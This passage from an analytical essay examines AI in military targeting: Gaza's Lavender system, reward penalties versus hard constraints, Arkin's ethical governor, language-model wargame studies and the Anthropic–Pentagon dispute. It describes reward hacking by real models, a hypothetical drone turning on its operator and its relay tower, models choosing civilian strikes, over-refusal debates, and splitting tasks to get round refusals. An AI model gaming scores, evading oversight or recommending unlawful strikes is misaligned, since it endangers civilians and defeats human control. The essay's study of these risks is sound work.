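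If Lavender listed 37,000 people, as reported, and the 90 percent accuracy found in the sample held for all of them, roughly 3,700 were on the list by mistake. The number killed by mistake could be much smaller, because the military did not attack everyone on the list and officers may have removed some errors. The estimate of 3,700 could be too low if the cut-off fell after staff checked the sample. A confidence level of 80 percent does not mean that 80 percent of the names are correct.

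Mistaken identity may not be the main source of civilian deaths. Under a threshold of 15 expected civilian deaths per strike, a commander could approve 100 strikes on correctly identified junior militants that were together expected to kill up to 1,500 civilians. Cutting the identification error rate from 10 percent to zero would not reduce that permitted total.

A security official who had worked on earlier operations told +972 Magazine that before the war, staff did not regularly mark the homes of junior members for bombing. If a house was marked "Collateral Damage 5" (up to five civilians were likely to die), superiors did not always approve the strike, and did so only when a senior commander lived there. In the new war, according to another source, a general directive could authorise every target file at or below a given collateral damage number. Officers then no longer had to justify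 the expected civilian deaths for each target.

### AI, incentives, policy or political will?

The military's own counts of the targets it attacked offer a partial test of what AI changed. +972 Magazine collected them for five campaigns, and dividing by the number of days gives the rate:

| Campaign | Targets attacked | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| From December 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
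| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The Directorate's AI was already running in 2021, yet the air force attacked fewer targets a day than in 2012. The rate roughly tripled in 2023, after 7 October changed what Israel's leaders wanted from the military. So the software was not enough to speed up the bombing. But the military may have needed it to sustain the new rate for more than a month, since earlier campaigns had run out of targets at less than half that rate. The definition of a target may also have changed between wars, which would affect the comparison.

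One of Trew's sources said that in 2014 commanders who had run out of targets told the air force to keep dropping bombs to "make noise". Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans that collects testimony, published a soldier's account of preparing a target list for a ground advance into Gaza. His commander kept telling him to add artillery targets, including a line of houses about which the army had no intelligence, because he did not want to risk his troops. Commanders like this did not need Lavender to choose targets, so if the software had been unavailable in 2023, they might have replaced some of the attacks on named individuals with cruder bombardment.

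Some policy changes did not depend on AI. Before 2023, military protocol allowed attacks on power targets, a category planners had used since 2014, only after residents had left, which could take two or three hours of phone calls, warning missiles and drone checks. +972 Magazine found at least two cases early in the new war in which residential high-rises collapsed after the military bombed them without warning. The air force's chief of staff confirmed that it no longer made small warning strikes on roofs "where there is an enemy". The military says it gave other warnings, including more than 25,000 live phone calls. Half of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were power targets.

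Bombing people in their homes was deadly to families even before Lavender. An Associated Press investigation of the 2014 war found that about 89 percent of those killed in air attacks on family homes were unarmed residents. In 2023 the military attacked many more homes. By 11 November, according to UN data, at least 312 families had lost ten or more members, compared with 20 in the entire 2014 war. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites Israeli military data indicating that 83 percent of the Palestinians killed by May 2025 were civilians. That figure covers every kind of attack, so it does not measure the effect of AI. Hamas also bears some responsibility. Even sources critical of the Israeli campaign told +972 that Hamas deliberately put civilians at risk and tried to stop them from leaving.

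The causes can't each be given a percentage of the civilian deaths, because they multiply each other. Civilian deaths equal the number of strikes times the average number of civilians killed in each. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an army makes 100 strikes and each kills two civilians, for a total of 200. If software triples the number of strikes, the total rises to 600, and it rises by the same amount if commanders instead accept six deaths in each strike. If both happen, the total is 1,800. Of the 1,600 additional deaths, the software alone would have caused 400 and the new threshold alone another 400. The other 800 occur only because the two changes came together, so there is no correct way to divide them between the two.

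The causes also reinforce each other. A policy of bombing junior militants in their homes has little effect when an army cannot find them, but it becomes tempting once software can list tens of thousands. Lucy Suchman, who studies how people work with machines, observes that Israel's emphasis shifted from the precision of data-driven targeting to productivity on an industrial scale. Officers made that change through their decisions about how to use the tools they had.

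Of the four, political will and the policies that followed from it probably came first. Leaders demanded damage, commanders raised the thresholds and dropped precautions, and all of them could have chosen differently with the same software. Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, argues that the technology helps excuse such political choices. Goodfriend (2024), in *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, likewise holds the military leadership responsible, along with the technology companies that assist it.

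AI probably contributed most by increasing the supply of named targets, above all junior militants whom analysts would once have had no time to find. The effect of incentives is the hardest to measure. Testimony about them predates the war and comes from several independent people, but nobody has compared teams under strong and weak pressure for output, as Acemoglu and colleagues did with Colombian brigades. The incentives most likely affected how thoroughly targets were checked. At 20 seconds each, one officer can review 100 targets in 33 minutes. At an hour each, the same review would take 100 hours, or about 13 people working eight-hour shifts, in a Directorate with a staff of hundreds. Not all of them could do that work, and some strikes could not wait an hour. But a strike on a family home where a junior militant sleeps every night can usually wait that long, and the military had enough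 people to spend an hour on each such target if it had valued a rejected target as highly as a new one.

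## Can a weapon's programmed objective outweigh its programmed limits?

The rewards in Colombia, Vietnam, Ukraine and Gaza influenced people, who also had consciences and careers to consider. A machine trained to maximize a score is guided only by that score and whatever limits its designers add. If violating a limit only deducts points, a valuable enough target can outweigh the deduction. Designers can instead place the limit outside the score so that no number of points can override it, but the limit then works only as well as the software that detects when it applies.

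### How a machine learns from a score

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), a study of AI for wargames, contrasts it with supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers. To teach a program chess this way, people would have to give it examples of the best move in each position it might meet. In reinforcement learning, the program, called the agent, tries actions and receives a numerical reward that depends on the results. Training then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns each situation into an action, so that the agent receives more reward.

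A simulated attack drone might fly many thousands of practice missions this way. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward function assigns these rewards and is the only part of the training that represents the purpose of the mission.

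Small differences in the reward function can change when an agent shoots. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an agent built for a simulated air combat contest run by the Pentagon's research agency. Its engineers trained one shooting policy with a larger reward for gun shots at close range and another with the same reward at any distance. The first policy took the most damaging shots, even when they exposed the aircraft to a counterattack. The second held a position from which it could keep scoring, even if each shot earned little.

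Some reward functions leave civilians out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike* (2023) trains an agent in simulation on a reward that depends on the value of the targets it destroys. That is unremarkable in an abstract study of weapon allocation. But if someone used the same reward function in a city, two attacks that destroyed the same target would earn the same reward, however many bystanders each killed.

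### A penalty or a limit

Designers who want to include civilians can subtract points for harming them. The system then maximises:

expected mission points − λ × expected civilian harm

The number λ sets how many points each unit of harm costs. Alternatively, designers can impose a hard constraint. The system still maximises expected mission points, but only among attacks that satisfy:

probability of a civilian death ≤ 5%

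Suppose a drone earns 10 points for destroying a target and loses 50 for a civilian death. It is certain to hit the target, and there is a 15 percent chance that the attack will also kill a civilian. The expected score for attacking is:

10 − (0.15 × 50) = +2.5

Holding fire scores zero, so the drone attacks. A drone with the 5 percent constraint would hold fire even if the target were worth 10,000 points.

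The obvious remedy is a bigger penalty. At 200 points per civilian death, the first drone also refuses any risk above 5 percent for this target. The two designs come apart again when the target becomes more valuable, because the risk that the penalised drone accepts is the target's value divided by the penalty:

| Value of target | Highest risk accepted, penalty of 50 | Highest risk accepted, penalty of 200 | Highest risk accepted, hard constraint |
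|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| 40 points | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 100 points | any | 50% | 5% |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, explains that a robot penalized 100 points for a collision may still collide if its expected gains elsewhere are larger, if the designers set the penalty too low, or if it misjudges an unfamiliar situation. Researchers still use penalties. In *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026), a simulated drone earns points for nearing its destination and loses them for flying where the enemy can detect it. The limits on where and how long it may fly are also penalties.

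*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that, for one class of problems, a large enough penalty will keep the best policy within whatever level of risk the designers choose, however small. Finding and using that penalty is harder. According to *CSPO* (2026), penalties often have to be very large or specially tuned to each problem, which can make training erratic and the resulting agent too cautious. If a drone hardly ever attacks, it is safe for civilians but useless to its commander, who will probably ask the engineers to reduce the penalty.

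A hard constraint isn't always closer to the law than a penalty. Proportionality allows more expected harm when the military advantage is greater, and a penalty imitates this trade-off better than a fixed cap. A 5 percent cap on the risk to civilians would stop a drone from hitting a launcher about to fire on a city if the strike carried a higher risk. It would also permit a 4 percent risk of harming a civilian to hit a target worth 1 point. With a penalty of 50 points for harming a civilian, that attack has an expected score of −1, so the penalised drone would hold fire. Hard constraints suit absolute rules, such as the ban on attacking someone who has surrendered. For proportionality, a designer would probably want both, but would still have no legal authority for any particular penalty weight λ.

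### A limit applied to an estimate

Many methods said to respect a constraint apply it only to an average. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out that an agent can satisfy such a constraint overall while breaking it on individual runs. For example, if 900 attacks carry no risk to civilians and 100 carry a 50 percent risk, the average would meet a 5 percent limit. *Safe Score Matching* requires the agent to obey the constraint at every step. However, a cap on each attack, like the casualty thresholds in Gaza, does not limit the total harm.

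A more serious weakness is that the system can only compare the cap with its own estimate of the risk. If the true risk is 15 percent and the software estimates 4 percent, the drone attacks, and its log records the attack as within the cap. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. They warn that such failures can be hard to detect because nobody can fully inspect how the model works.

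Searching through many targets makes this worse. Suppose that 1,000 possible attacks each carry a true risk of 15 percent, and the software estimates 900 of them correctly but wrongly rates the other 100 below 5 percent. The system rejects the 900 and carries out the 100. Although 90 percent of the software's estimates were correct, every attack it allowed broke the limit, and about 15 would kill a civilian. A penalty does not protect against the same mistake, because an attack with an estimated risk of 4 percent still has an expected score of 8 points with the penalty included.

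Designers can reduce the problem by applying the cap to the highest plausible risk instead of the best single estimate. The drone would then hold fire more often when its view was poor. This helps only if the software detects that the view is poor, and it may fail to do so in the places its training did not cover.

### High scores that defeat the purpose

Even with perfect estimates, a system can score well while doing its job badly, because the score is only a stand-in for what the designers wanted. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagine a weapon tasked with reducing the enemy's presence, which its designers measure by how much gunfire it detects. The weapon starts attacking construction sites and fireworks, because destroying them also makes the area quieter. Engineers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

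Colijn and Podar distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent learns the wrong goal in training and the error shows only in new conditions. In their example, a surveillance drone meant to follow enemy movements starts tracking aid convoys. Designers can fix the gunfire weapon by scoring it on a better measure, but that may not help the surveillance drone if enemy and aid trucks always behaved alike in its training.

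All of these scenarios are invented, and some assume a great deal. In one, a weapon keeps adapting during a war until it selects bridges and power plants as targets. This could not happen in that way if its software stopped learning before deployment. Colijn and Podar conclude that nobody can reliably control autonomous weapons, but their examples show only that testers who check nothing but the score can pass a dangerous system.

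Evidence from real AI systems comes from uses other than weapons. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reported that some of the most capable models had raised their scores on its software tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the work. When testers asked one of these models whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, its answer was no. A model can therefore describe its instructions correctly and still act against them. These models were software agents, and their behaviour does not show how often a weapon would act similarly.

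### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story about a weapon overriding its limits never happened, according to the US Air Force. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the service's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London about a simulated drone whose task was to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator made the final decision on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying missiles, but the operator sometimes refused permission. "It killed the operator," Hamilton said, because the operator was preventing it from achieving its objective. He said trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

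After the story spread, Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke". As The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was* reports, he said the scenario was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never tested weaponised AI in this way, in reality or in simulation, but he still thought the outcome was plausible. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, also denied that the service had run any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no evidence that the incident took place, but could not check every simulation the Air Force and its partners might have run. It also could not establish who devised the thought experiment.

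The story therefore provides no evidence of how any actual system behaved, but it is a useful design puzzle. The War Zone asked why anyone would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of making such attacks impossible. This is again the choice between a penalty and a constraint. The move to the communication tower illustrates why forbidding bad actions one at a time may not be enough.

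A drone would gain nothing by killing its operator if it needed the operator's approval for each launch, because a dead operator cannot give it. Killing the operator would help only if the drone were allowed to fire unless the operator refused. Designers can remove that incentive by requiring the drone to hold fire until it receives approval, provided that its software cannot alter or bypass the permission check.

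### Arkin's ethical governor

Roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues that machines could obey the law of war better than soldiers do, has designed a way to separate a weapon's limits from its objective. His "ethical governor," named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast, sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon itself.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes how an "ethical governor" would control a weapon's decision to fire. The governor first checks whether the law of war or the rules of engagement forbid the attack. If the attack is allowed, the governor checks whether the weapon's orders require it, and holds fire if they don't. Both tests are yes-or-no, so a target's value cannot outweigh them. The governor then assesses proportionality by estimating the chance of success and likely harm to civilians, and looks for the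 option that does the least collateral damage given the target's importance.

Arkin's team built a prototype with US Army funding and ran it in simulation. In one test, a drone found enemy troops at a funeral. Its attack software proposed a strike, and the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a protected cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor ruled out every release point that would damage either building, and approved one that might kill the people in the taxi.

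In the second test, the limit on collateral damage varied with the target's military importance, so it was not a hard limit. The prototype rated importance from 1 to 5, using made-up values, and allowed no collateral damage at 1 but even high collateral damage at 5. Raising a target's rating therefore loosens the restriction on killing civilians, and a headquarters that rewards strikes gives its staff a reason to raise ratings.

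Human Rights Watch objects that machines cannot make the judgements the rules require. In its example, a frightened mother runs towards a soldier, shouting at her two children to stop playing with toy guns. A soldier could understand the scene, but a machine might identify two armed people and a third running at it. A robot sentry that has shot an intruder may also be unable to tell whether he is faking an injury or is too badly hurt to fight, and may shoot him again.

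The prototype partly addressed this by requiring a minimum level of certainty about a target, set before the mission, and its design allowed for manoeuvres to get a better view. That would help if the software was uncertain about the toy guns, but not if it was wrong with high certainty. The governor depends on accurate identification, which Arkin's team assumed would eventually be possible. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2012, which weakens the objection about what machines can see, but working out what the mother intends is a different problem.

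In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that comparing a weapon's governor to a steam engine's hides a conflict of interest that makes effective control impossible. An engine's owner wants the governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast may destroy itself, but an army that wants a target destroyed may lose something whenever the governor blocks an attack. Arkin's design lets operators override some constraints, although changing the stored rules of the law of war requires special two-key permission.

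"Impossible" goes too far, since armies already accept no-strike lists and other limits that keep them from attacking some targets. But Matthias is right that the governor's strength depends on who can edit it, and why. He also thinks it leaves out conscience and dissent. A governor can block an attack that breaks its rules, but it has no way to challenge the rules themselves.

Rules that only forbid actions also leave out some duties. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, uses the example of a delivery robot crossing a narrow bridge. Designers can use a "shield", a component that blocks forbidden actions, to stop the robot from pushing people off. But a shield cannot make the robot rescue someone who is already drowning, because rescue is an action the robot has to learn. The law of war has duties of both kinds. A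 shield could block an attack on a hospital, but warning civilians and verifying a target require the weapon, or someone supervising it, to act.

It is unclear whether any military has adopted the governor. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in their projects and hear little back, and that he did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use his.

### Machines that ask a person

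A system that is unsure could hold fire and ask an operator. In the earlier example, an immediate attack had an expected score of 2.5 points. Suppose the operator has a better view and can tell whether a civilian is in danger. If the drone asks, it has an 85 percent chance of attacking safely and earning 10 points, and a 15 percent chance of being stopped and earning nothing. Its expected score is then 8.5, so even a drone trained purely on points does better by asking, as long as the penalty for delay is less than 6 points. If designers set a larger penalty, training will teach the drone not to ask, even though it still can.

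Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) present the most developed theory of such systems in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They object to ordinary trial and error for autonomous weapons and surgical robots because some mistakes are irreparable. Their agent can ask a mentor what to do whenever a situation seems unfamiliar. They prove that, over time, its average performance approaches the mentor's and it asks less and less often.

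The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. In targeting, two scenes can look alike but differ in the one fact that matters. A farmer digging beside a road at night may look so much like men who were planting bombs that the agent would not ask its mentor about him. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor's performance, so matching a mentor who approves attacks carelessly is no protection.

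It can also take a very long time to become useful. In the worst case that the proof covers, the average shortfall per decision shrinks roughly in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With one dimension, halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many decisions. With ten dimensions it takes about 4 million times as many, and a battlefield has far more than ten. Actual performance may be much better than this bound, but then the reassurance has to come from testing, not from the theorem.

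Asking also requires a working connection, and enemies jam communications. If the weapon attacks when it gets no answer, it is unrestrained whenever the link fails, but if it holds fire, the enemy can stop it from attacking by jamming the link. A military that bought autonomous weapons because jamming cuts off its remotely piloted ones will be tempted to let them attack without an answer.

### What is known about weapons in use

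There is little public evidence that any fielded weapon decides when to fire using a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 military AI systems, 14 of them deployed by 2024, and give each system's use and developer but not its training method. The research on air combat and weapon assignment took place in simulation. *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which studied military applications, concluded that the methods of the time needed more work before anyone relied on them for critical missions. Militaries keep most technical details secret, so such a weapon may exist despite the lack of public evidence.

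Older autonomous weapons mostly follow fixed rules. The Israeli Harpy, deployed in the late 1980s, uses simple tracking functions to find radars, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider such weapons predictable. A fixed rule has no score to maximise, so nothing in it can outweigh a limit. But if the rule is to attack any radar that emits a certain signal, the weapon will attack one beside a school unless another rule forbids it.

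Other systems use image-recognition models, which engineers usually train on labelled pictures. The Russian Lancet, a loitering munition widely used in Ukraine, reportedly has AI-based targeting. A recognition model does not plan actions to collect points, so its training would not lead it to attack an operator or a communication tower. Engineers make the trade-off between hitting targets and sparing civilians earlier, when they decide how bad each kind of mistake is. If they treat missing a launcher as nine times as bad as a false alarm, the model does best by flagging any object with more than a 10 percent chance of being a launcher. An officer who doesn't know about that choice may mistake the flag for a firm identification.

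## Do language models hold back when they help choose targets?

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude writes text in reply to text. An officer can ask one to summarise the intelligence on a building, rank ten buildings as targets or say whether a strike is wise. The model can show restraint by refusing to answer or by advising against the strike. A model that often refuses may still recommend unlawful strikes when it does answer, so researchers have to test both how often it refuses and what it recommends.

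### Where a refusal comes from

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. They then train it on examples of good replies and reward it for replies that raters prefer. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* that developers usually teach models to refuse dangerous requests at this second stage. Some also run a separate filter that blocks replies.

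A model's reply also depends on the text it receives. The organisation deploying it normally writes standing instructions, called a system prompt, which can give the model a role and tell it what not to do. The user's wording matters too, so a model that refuses a request to "choose someone to kill" might comply with a request to "rank these sites by military value".

A language model is harder to predict than a weapon with a fixed objective. If a drone maximises a known score, an engineer can calculate the level of risk at which it will attack. A language model is also trained with scores, but these rate its replies on many subjects, and the tendencies it develops vary with the role it is given and the wording of its prompt. People can find out how restrained it is only by testing it, and the results may not hold under different instructions.

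FitzGerald and colleagues tested refusals with 221 questions written by US Army veterans. They wanted questions that soldiers would realistically ask and that a model would probably refuse. Of 31 public models, DeepSeek R1 answered the most, at 67 percent, and GPT-5 Nano the fewest, at 1.5 percent. Claude 4.5 Opus answered 39 percent and GPT-5.2 answered 4 percent. Because the veterans chose the questions this way, these figures are weak evidence of how often models refuse soldiers in general.

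The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds language models for the military, and they count every refusal as a failure. Their complaint is partly reasonable, because refusing to tell a soldier how terrorists operate when he is trying to stop them doesn't help him or make any civilian safer. But every question in the test is meant to be legitimate, so a model that answered everything, including unlawful requests, would get a perfect score. An army that bought models based on this score alone would make the same mistake as Holmstrom and Milgrom's homeowner, who paid for punctuality and got no attention to detail.

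### Hospitals on the menu

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested which targets models choose when they do answer. Drinkall ran 90 simulated wars, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Each war began when a fictional country, Oceana, launched a surprise attack on its neighbour Eastland. A single model played all six countries for 14 turns. Drinkall set ten of each model's wars in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

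On every turn, the model playing each country received an account of events so far and chose up to three actions from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, with five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as ports and power stations, and five on civilian sites such as a hospital and a refugee camp. The other 15 included peace talks, a ceasefire, sanctions and waiting, so a model could always choose not to strike.

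Drinkall counted every strike on a civilian site as a conflict with the principle of distinction. He counted dual-use strikes separately, because such places can be lawful targets if they meet the test in Article 52 of Additional Protocol I. (Only people can break the law of war, so he treats the counts as a measure of what a model might lead its users to do.)

To measure severity, he gave each dual-use and civilian option a casualty value, which was the average number of civilians killed in the three deadliest attacks of that type he could find in a conflict database covering 2015 to 2024. The values range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. They are rough, and the paper is inconsistent about two of them. Its main table lists a commercial airport where the appendix and the menu have a school, and the two tables give different values for a refugee camp.

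| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars with any civilian strike | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per war | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per war | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| Turns with a civilian strike, turns 1–4 | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Turns with a civilian strike, turns 10–14 | 47.3% | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| Average casualty value per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
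| Average casualty value per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

The average casualty value covers only dual-use and civilian strikes. Across all three models, it rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

Llama chose civilian targets in significantly more wars than GPT-4o or Gemini did, while the gap between those two could be due to chance. The three models did not differ significantly in how often they struck dual-use targets, and the region made little difference to how often they struck civilian ones. Drinkall concludes that an army choosing a model is also choosing a level of legal and moral risk.

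Civilian strikes were a small share of the actions available to the models. Six countries taking three actions per turn over 14 turns can take 252 actions per war, and Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes, about 1.4 percent of that total. But the strikes were concentrated in certain wars. Wars with any civilian strikes averaged about five for Llama and Gemini, and between four and five for GPT-4o. The models differed much more in how often they began attacking civilians than in how many strikes they made in those wars. This pattern is tentative because Gemini had only five such wars.

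### Why did restraint weaken?

The set-up probably explains part of the result. The system prompt told each model that it was "the decision authority" of its country and should treat its decisions as affecting real lives. The prompt did not instruct the model to follow the law of war, though a military would presumably include that instruction. Oceana's profile described it as ready to escalate and convinced that military dominance was the clearest path to security. Drinkall himself says that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression.

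The published menu gives no expected death tolls, so a high average casualty value shows that a model chose worse kinds of target, not that it accepted a stated number of deaths. There is also no comparison with human players.

The increase over time is harder to dismiss, because the menu stayed the same throughout. The growing record of attacks in the model's input may have made further attacks a more likely continuation. Or the war may have got worse and the models retaliated, as human leaders might. Because one model played every country, they would all have shared any tendency to retaliate, and each retaliation would have tended to provoke more. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing a model a violent history on its first turn, or by keeping the war calm for 14 turns.

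Drinkall adapted his simulation from a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, which scored how far models escalated a crisis and found that some escalated more than others. He also cites a comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which models and national security experts made different choices, including about how aggressive to be. But Emery, whom Drinkall also cites, suggests that abstract, computer-assisted wargames themselves tend to produce more escalation because they hide the human cost. These studies are a warning against giving a model the role of a country trying to win, but they are weaker evidence about how a model behaves when an officer asks it to check one target.

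### Do newer models do better?

AI companies have since replaced all three models that Drinkall tested. In March 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues published *WARBENCH*, which tested nine leading models on 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945. They disguised the countries and discarded scenarios that models appeared to have memorised. The legal part of the test presents attacks that make tactical sense but raise problems under the law of war, such as human shields, cultural sites or a military target beside a protected building. A model's compliance score is the share of these problems for which it recommends a lawful course of action.

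Li and colleagues report that the best commercial models "maintain functional compliance", while small models designed for field devices broke the law in nearly 70 percent of cases. Asking models to reason step by step reduced violations, but compressing them to fit weaker hardware made their decisions much worse. An army that tests a large model in a data centre may therefore learn little about the small model its troops rely on when jamming cuts their connection.

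The good results for large models are encouraging but do not show that the problem Drinkall found has gone away. *WARBENCH* tests decisions in limited, local engagements. GPT-4o and Gemini would also have looked safe if Drinkall had stopped after four turns, when GPT-4o had a civilian strike in fewer than 1 percent of turns and Gemini had none. Researchers would need to test newer models in long campaigns too to find out whether they stay restrained.

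### From a simulation to a targeting cell

In Drinkall's simulated wars, the model's choices always took effect. In a targeting cell, where people prepare the strikes, someone would probably notice a hospital on the list. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US forces reportedly needed approval from the secretary of defense or the president for a strike expected to kill 30 civilians. Every civilian option on Drinkall's menu has a casualty value above 30.

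Staff would find it harder to catch a plausible mistake, such as a model describing an apartment block as a command post and giving fluent reasons. A simulation that correctly labels a hospital cannot measure this risk or show what officers do with a cautious answer. If the model advises against a strike, an officer under pressure to produce targets can reword the question or ask a different model, and the file may contain only the answer that supported the attack.

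Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and the international lawyer Jessica Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that a proper test has to cover the model together with its data, its interface, its operators, the chain of command and the speed of the operation. A model that does well on its own may do badly when staff have only seconds to judge each output. Experienced staff with enough time could also make good use of a mediocre model.

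### Who decides whether a model may decline?

A company can restrict military use of its model by contract as well as by training. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The department later sought to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two of these uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government rejected any restrictions, according to Metz in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

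On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The designation allows the department to keep Claude out of its contractors' defence work.

The government argues that the state decides which lawful operations to carry out, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Trump said no such company would "dictate how our great military fights and wins wars", WFMD reported. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the argument more soberly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He writes that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business, but that commanders face uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses. The argument has force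 because a company sees little of the intelligence behind an operation, and voters cannot remove its executives.

The government that wants to use the model is also the first to judge what is lawful. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, a supplier could not hold the military to restraints that the law does not require, such as the limits on airstrikes that Hegseth relaxed in 2025.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it for speaking publicly. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". But the department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From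 DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case covers risks from an "adversary", while the second covers "any person" who might manipulate a system.

The appeals court's reasoning applies directly to model refusals. The government had evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and it feared that people could die if the model refused during an operation. The majority found that fear reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority also held that Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. A critical analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals.

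Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing. That is a good reason not to depend on it in combat. But if nobody can predict when a model will decline a lawful request, it is also hard to predict when it will recommend an unlawful strike, and removing the refusals would not solve that problem.

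The designation the appeals court upheld was still in force in late November 2026. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive.

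The dispute has given every company that sells AI to the Pentagon a commercial reason to train its models to refuse less. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. Nothing in the dispute creates a matching penalty for companies whose models recommend unlawful strikes.

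### What the company's limits leave out

Shoker and Dorsey think the argument over company "red lines" leaves out most of the danger. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not affect decision-support systems, and US forces used language models for decision support in the 2026 Iran war. Even if Anthropic had won both of its exceptions, an officer with 20 seconds per target could still have been working from Claude's list. Shoker and Dorsey add that narrow limits give companies a reputation for responsibility while their products speed up targeting.

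Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael describes Anthropic's limits as much broader. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said the company's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. If he is right, those terms could rule out a good deal of decision support. But MeriTalk and Metz describe only the two exceptions, and his account is hard to reconcile with the military's use of Claude in the Iran war.

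A company could try to limit decision support by training its model to refuse to nominate people for attack. This would strengthen Thayer's objection, because the supplier would be interfering in routine operations. Staff could also bypass the refusal unintentionally by dividing the work. One analyst might ask the model to summarise a man's phone records, another to match the phone to an address, and a third to sort a list of addresses by priority, without any of them asking it to choose someone to kill. Shoker and Dorsey instead want states to prove, before deployment, that the whole process complies with the law of war, and companies to supply the information needed for that proof. Developers' own safety tests do not currently cover that law.

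## Can a commander who approves each strike supply the restraint?

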